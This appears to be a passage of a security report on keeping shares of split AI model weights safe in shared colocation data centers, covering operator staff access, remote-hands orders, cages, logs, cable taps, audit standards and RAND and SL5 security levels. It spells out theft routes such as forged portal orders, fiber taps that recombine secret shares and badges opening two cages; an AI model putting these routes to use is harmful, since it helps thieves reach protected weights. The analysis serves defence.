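CoreWeave reviews the security of its data center providers but says it cannot ensure that their measures would be enough to prevent a cyberattack. That statement is about cyberattacks, but much the same limit applies to physical access, because a review shows the tenant what the operator's controls looked like at the time and gives it no authority over the operator's staff.

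### When different operators aren't separate

Digital Realty's customer list includes Equinix, which rents 14 locations from it. This complicates the last row of the table. A designer might put one share with each company because they are competitors with separate operations. If Equinix's share were in one of those 14 locations and Digital Realty's were elsewhere in the same building, Digital Realty might have some access to both, depending on the lease. As a landlord, it may supply only the building and the power, while Equinix's own guards control the rooms.

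Data centers under one name can also have different operators. Digital Realty counted 310 data centers at the end of 2025 but did not manage 49 of them, including 25 in São Paulo. Tenants in São Paulo and Frankfurt may both think of Digital Realty as their operator but depend on different companies' technicians. The risk from a lone employee or a stolen password depends more on which company employs the guards and runs the access system than on which one owns the shares in the building.

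A sale can also leave tenants of two different operators with the same one, even if no tenant moves. In February 2026, Digital Realty announced an agreement to buy TelcoHub 1, a working 1.5-megawatt data center in Malaysia that it called one of the country's leading connectivity hubs. It closed a purchase of that size in Malaysia in June. If one share holder rented in that building and another already rented from Digital Realty, they would have had two operators in May and one in July. A designer who checked the operators only when the scheme started would miss the change.

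Cloud companies rent from each other. CoreWeave says several of the hyperscalers it competes with are also its customers. A developer might place one share with CoreWeave and another with a hyperscaler. If the hyperscaler ran its share on capacity rented from CoreWeave, CoreWeave would own the machines holding both. That would be worse than a shared building, because CoreWeave's staff would control software on the servers as well as physical access to them.

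### Testing the claim that rivals share a floor

Shah and Feldman argue in a September 2026 *Lawfare* article that shared data centers make it easy for foreign spies to get near American AI models. They write that colocation accounts for more than 90% of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of its computing capacity. They warn that an American company could be training its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese tenant.

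The two figures measure different things. If "public" data centers are those that sell space to outsiders, most of them would be expected to be colocation. A half-megawatt network site also counts as one data center, the same as a 200-megawatt AI building, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of where AI models run. The estimate of a fifth is more relevant, but neither Digital Realty's nor CoreWeave's filings include a world total to check it against. It also depends on whether a building with a single tenant counts as colocation. CoreWeave leases or licenses the space for all its existing data centers, and a definition that excludes single-tenant buildings could leave out many of them, even though an outside company runs the building.

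Rivals are more likely to have servers in adjacent racks at network sites than at sites where the largest models are trained. CoreWeave's data centers average about 20 megawatts, enough for well over a hundred dense AI cabinets. It uses its larger sites for training and puts smaller ones close to customers to serve finished models quickly. A split model would need deployments of this smaller kind, which are more likely to have other tenants nearby.

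Shah and Feldman also argue that tenants can't be choosy, because vacancies have been close to zero for three years. Digital Realty's figures support this for some cities. In June 2026 its data centers were 98.6% full in Northern Virginia and 93.9% full in Singapore, but 71.9% full in London and 59.6% full in Hong Kong. One operator's occupancy doesn't describe a whole market, and a half-empty building may lack the power or cooling that AI chips need. Still, anyone holding a share of the weights who wanted to avoid a particular neighbor would probably have more options in London than in Northern Virginia.

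The claim that landlords rarely advertise which tenants share a floor is better supported. Digital Realty withholds half the names on a customer list that it publishes for investors, and it doesn't say which buildings the named customers use. Keeping addresses secret helps security, since a thief also has to find the right building. But it also hides the overlap between tenants from the parties holding shares of the weights, and the operator's own staff still know where the tenants are.

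The article mentions an American rule from January 2025 that would have required companies to keep model weights on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman consider the rule effectively dead. Even if it were in force, it would do little about a shared operator, because two parties holding shares of the weights can use entirely separate servers in the same building. Their minimum recommendation, that companies with frontier AI systems should know who their neighbors are, is more relevant to this problem.

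### Where the shares are

Filings record who pays for space but not which machines hold a given weight share. Oracle could keep that share at one of its 42 locations, at several or at none. Digital Realty adds that its direct customer may be a subsidiary or affiliate of the company on its list, so the name on a lease may not match the name in the scheme's design.

The location of a share can also change from week to week. CoreWeave advertises that customers can shift capacity between training and serving models, and cloud companies routinely move work when servers fail. A share that starts the month in a separate building could end it in a hall next to another holder's machines. Backups and spare copies kept for outages may be in yet another location.

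Only the share holders can supply the missing information, and even they may have to ask their cloud provider or landlord. Each holder would have to disclose every building where its share or a copy may be stored, the company whose staff control access there, and any landlord that can also enter, so that the developer could put the right sets in the adversary structure. The holder would also have to update the list before moving its share and whenever a building changed owners. Most of this information is confidential today, and disclosing it would let the developer, or anyone who broke into its systems, locate every share.

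## Operating rules for cages, escorts, remote hands and cross-connects

An operator's technicians aren't entitled to touch a tenant's servers just because they work in the same building. Operators publish rules on who may enter a tenant's space, who needs an escort and who may order work there. Most of these rules keep strangers and other tenants away from the machines. They restrict the operator's own staff much less, and those staff often enforce them.

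### One remote-hands job

Suppose a memory module fails in a server that holds a weight share, and the share holder's nearest engineer is three hours away. The share holder rents its cage from Equinix, so the engineer can order the work through Smart Hands, Equinix's remote-hands service. In the customer portal, the engineer selects the type of work, the data center, the cage and the cabinet. One order can cover several tasks, but only within a single cage.

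Some operators also take requests by phone. Cologix's *Policies & Procedures* (2023), a guide for tenants of a North American operator, rules out requests by email and requires support staff to call phone requesters back on a number already on file, without telling them which number. The call-back stops a caller who knows only the tenant's name and cage number. It may not stop someone who has taken over the tenant's portal account, because the phone number is part of the portal profile.

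The technician who takes the job usually already works in the building. According to Equinix's *Platform Security*, staff and visitors need at least two forms of authentication to get in, such as a biometric scan and a proximity card. A visiting engineer from the tenant would also need a government photo ID that matches the visitor list and a QR code from the portal, according to Equinix's *Entering and Exiting an IBX* (an IBX is one of the company's data centers).

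The technician opens the cage, finds the server and replaces the module. Equinix's *About Smart Hands* lists module replacement as a standard task, along with replacing disk drives, installing interface cards, restarting servers and carrying equipment between the cage and the loading dock. The engineer can message the technician during the work and, in some buildings, watch by video. The access system records the entry, and a camera films the cage door. Once the technician closes the order, the tenant can look up the order history and the cage's access log.

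The engineer can check that the server restarted with the right amount of memory. Nearly all the other evidence about the visit comes from the operator. If the technician spent four extra minutes at the next server, the log and the video might show only a slightly long visit, because the standard camera faces the door, not the racks.

Equinix's license agreement for US federal customers limits Smart Hands to visual and physical support of hardware, without access to customer data. This limits what technicians may do, but a technician who replaces a disk drive still handles it, so protecting the data depends on whether the tenant encrypted the drive. Digital Realty's *Hands & Eyes* covers much the same work as Smart Hands, including removing cards and switching servers off and on.

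Some services also let technicians interact with a tenant's software. Cologix technicians can type commands at a console that the tenant has installed, or attach a monitor and keyboard to a server. Equinix's *Submit a Smart Hands Order* describes a trial service in which a technician performs tasks on the tenant's laptop inside the cage while the tenant watches by video.

Technicians' tools could also spread malicious software between two cages that have nothing else in common. If a technician connects the same laptop to company A's equipment on Monday and company B's on Tuesday, malicious software on it might reach both. Cologix bars its staff from connecting Cologix devices to a tenant's network and from plugging USB drives into those devices. These rules block the easiest routes, but a Cologix laptop may still connect to the console port of a tenant's switch or firewall.

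### The portal account as a key

Equinix says that only customers can grant access to their equipment. But *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2023*, an article by Langer and Aslam on the company's blog, adds that a customer's request for Smart Hands automatically authorizes Equinix's technicians to access that customer's equipment.

Anyone who can place orders through a share holder's portal account can therefore send an honest technician to the holder's servers without going near the building. A forged order might ask the technician to remove a drive and ship it to a new address, or to install a card that arrived by courier. Both are routine jobs, so the technician has no obvious reason to refuse. A stolen drive is useless without its key if it is encrypted, but the card is more worrying because it would be inside a running machine.

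What an attacker can do with a stolen login depends on its permissions. Equinix lets a customer's administrator grant separate rights to order Smart Hands, order cross-connects, enter a cage unescorted, bring in guests and remove hardware without a shipping ticket. An employee who can only order Smart Hands can't put a stranger on the access list. A primary administrator can do all of this and can also create more primary administrators, so a careful holder of a share of the weights would have very few of them.

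The automatic authorization also has the benefit of tying a technician's entry to an order. If the technician's card opens the cage only while an order is active, a thief on the staff has to wait for an order or forge one. But if the card always works, the thief can enter at any time, and the rule matters only if someone later compares the door log with the orders.

A login stolen from A still gives no access to B's cage. But someone who controls the portal itself might be able to create orders for both companies, and different technicians could carry them out without noticing any connection.

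### Cages and locks

A cage mainly keeps other tenants away from a customer's servers. The penetration tester Holly Grace Williams told DCD, a trade publication, that an attacker can rent space in the target's building and then look for exposed ports in other cages. She recommended solid cages with narrow mesh, and alarms that go off when someone opens a rack while its tenant's staff are away.

Cage construction varies. According to *Data center security* (Ascierto and Traver, 2021), a report from Uptime Institute, which certifies and surveys data centers, mesh cages typically have a ceiling, and in rooms with a raised floor the mesh should continue down to the solid floor so that nobody can lift a tile outside the cage and crawl under the wall. Some cages have a double layer of mesh too fine for a thumb drive to pass through. The two-inch mesh of most Equinix cages would let through both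 a thumb drive and a network cable, so a share holder should keep its ports well away from the walls.

None of this stops a person who can open the door. Cologix fits cages and cabinets with keyed or combination locks, gives the tenant two sets of keys, and offers to store them on site. Its staff may remove cardboard boxes or disused equipment from a tenant's space without notice, so they evidently have a way in. 365 Data Centers reserves the right in its *Policies & Procedures* to enter a tenant's space to install or maintain equipment that supports the building.

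Control over an electronic access system is equivalent to holding a master key. The system's administrator may be able to add a card to one cage's access list or to every list in the building. Two cages could then fail together, as in the linked case of the invented calculation.

A tenant can ask to install its own lock. Equinix's *Physical Security for Installs and Deployments* describes two options. In the first, the tenant's reader works alongside Equinix's and can't override it, and the tenant must give Equinix two cards. In the second, Equinix removes its devices from the cage and the tenant controls the door alone. The tenant then bears the consequences if someone can't get in quickly, but Equinix keeps the right to enter in an emergency.

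The second arrangement effectively restrains a technician, whose card no longer works. It restrains the company less, because management can declare an emergency, and people who have tools and don't fear the guards can get through a mesh wall quickly. But a forced entry leaves damage, and the tenant's own system can record it. A thief who needs both shares on the same night has to avoid leaving such traces at both sites or accept that the holders may find out.

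Emergency access can cover equipment interference as well as fires and floods. Under the federal agreement, a tenant whose equipment interferes electrically or mechanically with the building or other tenants has one hour to stop it or authorize Equinix to act. After that, Equinix may take all reasonable steps to end the interference. 365 Data Centers can also move a tenant's equipment to comparable space in the building, normally with fifteen days' notice. A move could therefore put two share holders next to each other, even if they started on different floors.

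### Escorts and two-person rules

Escort rules apply mostly to outsiders. At Cologix, a badge holder must accompany every visitor. 365 Data Centers requires an authorized representative of the tenant to stay with any visitor who isn't on the tenant's access list. In both cases the tenant may be escorting its own guest, which protects other tenants but doesn't cover the operator's staff.

*Physical security* (Heslin and Lawrence, 2019), an Uptime Institute report, draws on interviews with seven data center operators about their practices. All seven escorted visitors at all times. Most also escorted outside maintenance workers, but at least two walked them to the right place and then left them to work alone. Many operators think escorting trained and vetted workers costs more than it is worth.

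The report also notes that an operator's senior managers normally need access to the whole building, technicians to designated areas, and guards to nearly everything. In colocation, however, guards and even senior staff may need the tenant's permission to enter a data hall. Once the tenant has approved the visit, nobody from the tenant has to be there. EdgeCore's *Badge use policy* likewise lets personnel into tenant-controlled areas if their badge is authorized for the space or they follow approved escort procedures, so those with an authorized badge need no escort.

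A two-person rule gives a tenant some of the protection of an escort. Equinix offers one as a custom order, which requires two people with access to the cage to present their credentials within a set time before the door opens. If both can be Equinix employees, the rule stops a lone technician but not two who cooperate. A tenant holding a share of the model weights would be better protected if one of the two had to be its own employee.

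That gives the tenant a veto, but someone has to be available to use it. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post around the clock takes more than four full-time employees. A large cloud company may already have engineers on site. A share holder with two cabinets probably doesn't, and it may have rented there so that the operator's technicians could do the work. It could post its own guards instead, although Cologix lets only law enforcement officers carry firearms in its buildings.

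### Logs and cameras

The operator normally runs the door readers, the log and the cameras, but tenants can see some of the records. Equinix's customers can order reports of entries to their cages, and Ascierto and Traver list access reports to tenants as one measure for securing a cage. A tenant holding a share of the weights can compare the report with its own orders and ask about any visit it didn't request.

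Comparing entry logs with work orders catches a technician who enters without an order and can't edit the log. It fails if the technician does extra work during a legitimate visit, because the entry matches an order. It also fails if someone deletes the record before the tenant sees it. Automatically sending the tenant a copy of the record at each entry would help with deletion, because the thief would also have to stop the copy.

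A badge reader identifies a card more reliably than the person carrying it. Ascierto and Traver warn that staff share cards where a card is the only check, and that specialist devices can clone some cards. A biometric reader makes it harder to get in with a shared or cloned card. Equinix lets tenants add their own readers alongside its own, but it doesn't allow biometric readers that the tenant manages.

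Equinix records its cameras continuously and keeps the video for a period set for each data center. Its 90-day minimum for keeping login records from its own servers doesn't apply to video or door records. The retention period matters because stolen weights may turn up long after the thief's visit. A tenant that learns in December of a theft in January needs video going back eleven months, so tenants should ask for the retention period in writing before they sign.

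Tenants can order extra Equinix cameras that cover particular rows or cabinets. These would show a technician working at the wrong server, but Equinix supplies and manages the cameras and records the footage. Tenants can also apply to install their own cameras, provided these film only the tenant's space, don't record sound and can't be steered. According to Equinix's *Can I deploy my own CCTV security equipment or biometric reader*, the tenant must first complete a data protection assessment, because the footage contains personal data about Equinix's employees.

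A tenant-owned camera that sends footage off-site is one of the few controls that restrain the operator as a whole. The operator can cut the camera's power or cover its lens, but the tenant would notice the gap. The camera wouldn't prevent a theft, though. The tenant would have to see the alarm, understand it and refresh its share before the thief reached the other holder.

### Cross-connects and the meet-me room

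Holders of weight shares have to exchange messages, which in a shared building usually travel through cables that neither holder controls. Carriers and tenants connect in a meet-me room, where the operator joins cables from different tenants' spaces at a panel. Cologix sends every connection through its meet-me room, manages all cabling outside the cages, and bans wireless links between tenants. 365 Data Centers owns the conduits between the meet-me room and the data rooms. The fast direct cable that Liu and colleagues recommend for share holders would therefore pass through the operator's space in either company's buildings.

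A technician can unplug, move or tap a cross-connect cable without entering a cage. Tapping an optical fiber involves inserting a splitter that sends part of the light to a second receiver. This briefly interrupts the link and leaves the signal slightly weaker. A tenant that watches for both effects might notice, but it could also mistake the interruption for maintenance.

Operators differ in how closely they monitor cross-connects. Equinix states in its federal agreement that it doesn't monitor them and that customers alone are responsible for monitoring their traffic. 365 Data Centers promises to monitor connections closely. When a tenant moves out of a Cologix building, local staff check whether data is still flowing in both directions before they disconnect a cable, so they can at least tell an active link from an idle one.

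What a tap reveals depends on which messages pass through it. In the earlier example, two companies multiply the secret weight, 37, and reveal only 17, which is the weight minus the dealer's random number, 20. With two companies, a tap on the cable between them shows only what each company already sees, and the scheme is designed to keep the weights from each of them.

The danger is greater if the dealer's messages run through the same room. Suppose the dealer splits the 20 into 65 and 55 and sends one piece to each company. Someone who taps both deliveries can add them to get 120, or 20 modulo 100. Adding the 17 from the third cable gives 37, which is the weight, without touching either company's server. Sending the original shares over unencrypted cables would be worse, because the tapper could read the 81 and the 56 directly. With three or more companies, someone who taps several links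 can also collect messages that no single company was meant to see together.

Link encryption prevents this if the two ends also verify each other's identity. The tap then yields only scrambled data, plus the timing and volume of the messages, which may show how busy the model is. Equinix leaves encryption to its customers on Fabric, its network service for connecting to other companies, and share holders should assume they must arrange it on physical cables too. The operator can still cut the link and stop the model. Encryption also doesn't protect against someone who has got past the cage and can read the keys out of a server's memory.

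### Cabinets, cages and whole buildings

Two share holders under one operator can make the technician's task easy or hard by what they rent.

| | Two cabinets in a shared room | Two cages | Two whole buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the last door | The operator | The operator, unless the tenant takes over the lock | The tenant, if the lease gives it control |
| Tenant's own cameras | Inside the cabinet, with approval | Inside the cage, with approval | Throughout its space |
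| Why operator staff are nearby | They serve every tenant in the room | They serve the room and enter for orders or building work | They maintain power and cooling, if the lease includes these |
| Cable between the holders | Through the operator's panels | Through the operator's panels | Often through the operator's campus |

Cabinets are the weakest choice. In shared rooms, Equinix allows no electronic lock except its own card-and-PIN system, so a tenant can't exclude that system as it can with a cage. A technician with orders for two cabinets in one room could complete both without going through another door. The tenant can still ask for a camera at the top of the cabinet, pointed straight down at anyone who opens it.

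A cage puts a wall around a tenant's servers and lets the tenant choose more of its own security, such as the lock and cameras. When two companies each hold part of a model's weights, the protection cages add depends heavily on whether the companies choose differently. If both accept the standard card reader, a single card may open both cages. If one has its own lock and remote camera, a thief needs a second method, and a breach of one cage is less likely to mean a breach of the other. Neither company can see what the other has chosen, so the developer would have to require these measures of both.

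A whole-building lease can also change the legal position. Equinix's federal agreement grants a license to use space, not a lease, but a sample lease clause in Law Insider's *Tenant* lets the landlord enter only after reasonable notice and in compliance with the tenant's reasonable security measures, which could include an escort. A whole-building lease is the clearest case in which a tenant might escort the operator's staff, though this depends on the lease terms and on the tenant having its own guards.

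Leasing a whole building doesn't necessarily keep the operator out, since the operator may still run the facility, as at CoreWeave's rented sites. A bare shell with the tenant's own guards offers much more protection than a finished building that the landlord runs, even if both leases cover every room.

### How far the operators' assurances go

Operators have good reasons to keep their staff away from tenants' data. DCD describes an industry norm under which operators protect the building and leave customers' hardware alone. A security executive at the operator Flexential said his company wouldn't change anything in a customer's environment without involving the customer. An operator caught stealing from a tenant could lose many of its other tenants, since security is its main product. Tenants can also decline remote hands and send their own engineers.

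In 27 years of collecting reports of abnormal incidents, Uptime Institute had recorded no data center outages caused by sabotage, according to Ascierto and Traver. But copying a weight share wouldn't cause an outage, so these reports are poor evidence about data theft. Ascierto and Traver rate the ability of shared colocation sites to isolate risk as "low", mainly because so many people have permission to enter.

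Screening is the main protection against a lone technician who wants to steal. Most of the organizations that Heslin and Lawrence interviewed required annual background checks for guards and data center staff. Equinix's *Best Practices for Data Center Risk Mitigation in 2026* (2026) describes an insider threat program that gathers and reports information about people with access. A background check can find a conviction or a false name, but Heslin and Lawrence point out that data centers can't simply screen trusted people for bad intent. Hiring problems and turnover may make screening harder. More than half of respondents to Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) reported difficulty finding qualified candidates, and turnover remained a problem.

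Refusing remote hands helps more in this case, because a technician then has no ordinary reason to be in the cage and would have to wait for building maintenance or an emergency on two occasions. The tenant must then visit to replace each failed part or have a spare machine that can take over. That seems reasonable for a holder with a small, stable group of servers, but it may not be for a neocloud with thousands of chips in a distant building.

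Several employees acting together can get around most standard controls. For example, two of them can satisfy a two-person rule that accepts any two cards. Heslin and Lawrence note that guards are often among the lowest-paid people on site and frequently work for an outside firm, which usually does their background checks. If the same firm guards two operators' buildings, a corrupt group within it might reach weight shares whose holders chose different operators to keep them separate. Requiring a second credential that only the tenant's employee holds would still hinder such a group.

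Reputation matters most as a deterrent when the operator's own management is considering the theft. The contracts deter it much less. Equinix's federal agreement caps its liability for a Smart Hands job at the fee for that job, although the cap doesn't prevent recovery under federal fraud laws. 365 Data Centers disclaims liability for theft and for any other breach of the building's security. Under these terms, either company would owe far less than the value of a leading model's weights. A holder of a weight share that fears the operator itself still needs its own protections.

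Reputation, staff screening and declining remote hands don't protect a tenant against a legal order. Equinix (2023) lists country-specific law enforcement procedures among the documents behind its ISO 27001 security certification, so it evidently expects such requests. Its federal agreement lets it disclose confidential information when a law or court requires it. The agreement also states that placing equipment in an Equinix building doesn't disclose the information on it to Equinix, so the confidentiality clause may not cover a weight share. An escort might at least let the tenant know that officials had come, unless the order required secrecy.

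The rules work best against an outsider who has stolen only some of the credentials they need. A call-back stops someone who merely sounds convincing on the phone, and a photo ID check catches someone using a borrowed QR code. EdgeConneX gives each visitor one permanent PIN for all its data centers, but it also texts some visitors a second PIN for the inner door. These checks help much less once the outsider controls a tenant's administrator account, because guards and technicians rely on that account to know whom to admit and which orders to follow.

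An account inside the operator's own systems is more dangerous because it might reach both share holders. In 2024, 43% of the operators surveyed by Uptime Institute let third parties into their internal networks, mostly for troubleshooting and service work, up from 38% in 2023. In its later security survey (2025), 15% of respondents reported unauthorized access as an issue in the previous three years. The surveys cover many kinds of data centers, and a contractor with network access can't necessarily change a cage's access list, but each connection is another possible route to the system that opens the doors. A share holder can make a forged order harder to carry out by requiring the technician to phone a named employee, on a number kept outside the portal, before opening the cage.

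## What audits and security standards check about operator access

Most tenants can't watch an operator's staff around the clock, so they rely on outside auditors. An auditor tests the operator's controls and writes one report, which the operator can give to all its tenants. The report is good evidence that the operator controls who gets a badge, but much weaker evidence about how a technician authorized to enter two tenants' cages uses that access.

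### What a SOC 2 report tests

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on whether a service company's security controls are suitably designed. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often a year. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. Criterion CC6.4 in its *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) requires a company to restrict physical access to its facilities to authorized people "to meet the entity's objectives". Under AICPA's guidance, the owner of a system should authorize each person's access, and the company should remove access that people no longer need and periodically compare access with job responsibilities. AICPA revised its guidance in 2022 but kept the 2017 criteria, according to Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*.

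Suppose 400 people have badges that open an operator's data halls. An auditor might pick 25 of them and ask for the approval behind each badge. The auditor might also check how soon badges stopped working for a sample of employees who left during the year, and look for proof that a manager reviewed the full list of badge holders every quarter. If one of the 400 badges opens a cage it shouldn't, the auditor has a one-in-sixteen chance of picking it. Sampling shows whether the approval process generally works, but it can easily miss a single badge with the wrong access.

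The criteria also cover insiders. CC7.2 requires a company to monitor its systems for signs of malicious acts, and the AICPA's guidance mentions unauthorized actions by authorized staff and the connection of unauthorized hardware. A technician who attaches a recording device to a server would fit both descriptions. But the guidance isn't a list of mandatory controls, and an operator whose cameras film only the cage doors is unlikely to notice the device.

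A SOC 2 auditor checks whether a company meets its own commitments. A colocation operator therefore can't fail the audit for letting the same technician into two tenants' cages unless it had promised not to.

### An operator's report from Germany

Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report* for its German data centers covers all of 2023. The auditor, Schellman, concluded that the controls were well designed and worked effectively in all material respects. Its single opinion covers 18 data centers, 16 of them on two streets in Frankfurt. Tenants at Weismüllerstrasse 19 and 21–23 would be in different buildings but rely on the same audit.

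The audit covers space, physical security, cooling, fire protection and power. It explicitly excludes cross-connects and all other services, so it does not cover remote hands. The auditor therefore tested how Digital Realty controls entry to the building and its suites, but not how a technician carries out a tenant's order once inside.

The report also covers only AICPA's criteria for security and availability, not its separate criteria for confidentiality. Digital Realty commits to maintaining "commercially reasonable industry standards" for physical security. A tenant holding a weight share might want much more protection, but it would have to negotiate for it and find someone to check it.

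Schellman signed the report on March 19, 2024, eleven weeks after the audit period ended, and warned readers against assuming that the controls would keep working. It also restricted who may rely on the report, mainly to Digital Realty's customers, prospective customers and certain business partners. A developer that rents chips in one of these buildings from a cloud company isn't Digital Realty's customer, so it may have no right to rely on the audit of the staff who guard its model.

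### Carve-outs and customers' duties

A cloud company that rents its data centers can handle the operator in its own SOC 2 report in two ways. Under the inclusive method, the cloud company's auditor also tests the operator's controls, which requires the operator's cooperation. Under the more common carve-out method, the report identifies the services the operator provides but leaves out the operator's controls. It also lists what the cloud company assumes the operator does, such as restricting entry to the data hall.

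AICPA's criterion CC9.2 still requires the cloud company to assess its vendors and business partners and manage the risks they pose. A cloud company often assesses the operator by reading its latest SOC 2 report. The cloud company can then get a clean opinion without its auditor visiting the data center.

Operators' reports also assign duties to tenants, who typically must keep their access lists up to date, tell the operator when an authorized employee leaves, and secure their own equipment. If a tenant forgets to take a former engineer off the list and that person later walks in and copies a weight share, the operator's controls may still have worked as described.

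Neither of the two reports necessarily covers who decides which technicians need access. The cloud company's report relies on the operator to decide this, while the operator's report may rely on each tenant to approve who enters its cage. The neocloud Lambda limits physical access to its own employees and to "data center providers with a specific need for access", according to its *Security posture*. A remote-hands technician could qualify, but the phrase doesn't specify who decides what counts as a need.

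### Two clean reports and one technician

Suppose companies A and B hold the two shares of a model's weights and rent cages in the same building from operator X. A technician on X's night shift handles orders from every tenant on the floor, so that technician's badge opens both cages.

A's auditor carves out X, confirms that A has read X's report and gives A a clean opinion. A different firm does the same for B. X's auditor happens to sample the technician's badge and finds that a manager approved the access, the job includes both cages and the last quarterly review confirmed the access. The badge passes because the technician needs access to both cages.

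The developer can collect three clean reports without learning that one person can enter both cages. A's and B's auditors had no reason to ask about each other's clients, and X's auditor saw two ordinary customers. AICPA's criterion CC6.3 requires companies to consider segregation of duties, which means keeping one person from holding roles that are dangerous in combination, such as requesting a payment and approving it. But X has no reason to apply that principle to A and B unless someone tells X that access to both cages is dangerous.

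A's and B's reports are mostly evidence about p in the earlier calculation, the risk that doesn't involve the building. Almost all the evidence about X's staff, and so about q and r, comes from X's report. The developer therefore has two separate assurances about the share holders but only one about the operator.

The missing check, for staff who can enter both cages, would take little work. The operator, X, could compare the two cages' badge lists and count the names that appear on both, and its auditor could confirm the count without giving anyone the names. The auditor could also check who can edit both lists. If the overlap were large, tenants A and B could ask X for separate teams or install their own locks. However, someone would first have to tell X or its auditor that the two tenants hold shares of the same model, which would also reveal which two cages a thief would need to target.

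### ISO/IEC 27001 and PCI DSS

Operators often hold two other security credentials, ISO/IEC 27001 and PCI DSS. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company assesses its risks, chooses controls to address them and records those choices in a statement of applicability. An outside body then certifies the company, normally for three years with yearly checks. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's standard for companies that handle card data, and it prescribes more of the details than ISO/IEC 27001 does.

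| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the detailed controls | The operator, within AICPA's criteria | The operator, after a risk assessment | The payment card industry |
| Escorts | Depends on the operator's controls | Depends on the operator's controls | Required for visitors in areas with card data |
| Door or camera records | No fixed period | No fixed period | At least three months for sensitive areas |
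| What a tenant usually receives | A report with the tests and their results | A certificate stating its scope | A summary of compliance and a division of duties |

The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 lists 14 physical controls, including entry, monitoring, work in secure areas, cabling and equipment maintenance. The cabling and maintenance controls are useful to holders of weight shares because Digital Realty's German audit left out cross-connects and remote hands. ISO's companion guidance recommends special attention to physical access in buildings that hold several organizations' assets. An operator could follow that advice by giving every tenant a locked cage and still let the same technician into all of them.

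PCI DSS has the strictest rules on entry. A company must base staff access to sensitive areas on each person's job, revoke it immediately when the person leaves and escort visitors at all times. But PCI DSS counts service workers as visitors only if they don't normally have access to the area, so a technician with a standing badge can work unescorted. An appendix covers keeping customers apart when they share a service provider's systems. The appendix exempts companies that provide only colocation, because their customers share a building but not computers, so it doesn't address the risk that a shared building poses to split weights.

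None of these rules apply to model weights unless the weights are on the same system as card data. The holder of a weight share could still write the rules into its contract with the operator.

### What CoreWeave's audit requirement establishes

CoreWeave requires its colocation providers to comply with SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 throughout their contracts, according to its March 2026 filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *CoreWeave, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). This is a useful minimum for a company that depends on its providers' staff, because a provider that let its audits lapse would risk breaching its contract.

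The requirement doesn't establish much about a particular cage. SOC 2 has no certificate or pass mark, and a report that lists failed controls is still a SOC 2 report, so "compliance" could mean several things. The filing doesn't specify whether the reports must be Type 1 or Type 2, which services the audits must cover, or whether they must include remote hands. A newly opened building may have no Type 2 report of its own for months, because the auditor has to test controls over a period of operation.

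CoreWeave also assesses its suppliers' security before hiring them, monitors them and requires them to report incidents, though an operator can report a theft only if it notices it. Even if every CoreWeave site complied fully, the same operator could still serve another holder of a share of the weights.

### RAND's security levels

Other standards start from the weights and the people who might steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on interviews with 32 experts. Each level describes the attackers a system can probably stop.

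| Level | Attackers | Examples of physical and personnel measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Use of cloud providers' data centers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Guards, authorized entry and visitor logs |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Logs of all access, no devices near the weights, no third-party access |
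| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, rigorous device inspections |

Data center audits are most likely to cover guards and visitor logs, which RAND places at security level 2 (SL2). RAND explicitly excludes insiders from the threats at that level and calls them one of the biggest risks for an SL2 system. Protection against a dishonest technician starts at SL3, which includes regular sweeps that might find a recording device left in a cage. A strict reading of SL4's ban on third-party access would rule out ordinary remote-hands work.

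Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that develops security measures for AI data centers. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated informally that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). The estimate is old and doesn't cover colocation operators, but it suggests that many developers' own defenses were still weak against insiders at the time.

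RAND's security levels describe how one organization protects its weights, and the benchmarks include no measure for an operator that serves several share holders. The benchmarks do require independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Two share holders whose cages open to the same badge are hardly independent, though a developer might want to count each as a layer.

RAND also warns that a less secure copy of the weights can undo an otherwise comprehensive defense, and a less secure backup of a share can do the same. In another list of controls for model weights, RAND nevertheless recommends regular backups in secure locations. The physical controls on that list are limited to authorized entry, badges, guards and surveillance.

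### The SL5 draft and classified facilities

The SL5 Task Force published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026. Many of its physical rules come from ICD 705, the US government's directive on rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Any machine with network access to the protected weights must be in a "Red Zone", an enclosure with continuous walls, floor and ceiling, motion sensors and no wireless devices. Everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors.

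Only people who have passed the strictest of five levels of vetting may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Someone with that clearance must escort vendors at all times, and the company must log everything the vendors do. Under these rules, which are far stricter than the operators' usual ones, an ordinary remote-hands technician could never work alone in a Red Zone.

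The protection against several employees acting together is less certain. The two-person rule doesn't require the two people to have different employers. If an operator's own staff could obtain the clearance, the same pair might be able to enter the Red Zones of two share holders. The draft's restrictions on second jobs wouldn't prevent this, because a technician who serves two tenants has only one employer.

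Thiergart and colleagues say a Red Zone can be in the same facility as areas that have no network path to the weights. They leave open whether the systems that hold the weights need their own rack, room or building, and how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. An operator's maintenance staff normally look after these shared utilities and fire systems, so the answers will largely decide whether colocation can meet the standard.

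Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves the facility, though the draft lists the value of this self-certification as an open question. An SL5 room would have much stronger controls than the average cage, but a tenant could have less independent evidence that those controls work than a SOC 2 report provides.

The draft has no rule for one operator that serves several holders of weight shares. It does address a similar risk in network equipment by requiring links between facilities to use two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that one compromised supplier can't expose the traffic. It also calls for diverse suppliers of critical components and services. Each company decides which components and services this covers, so a developer could include colocation operators.

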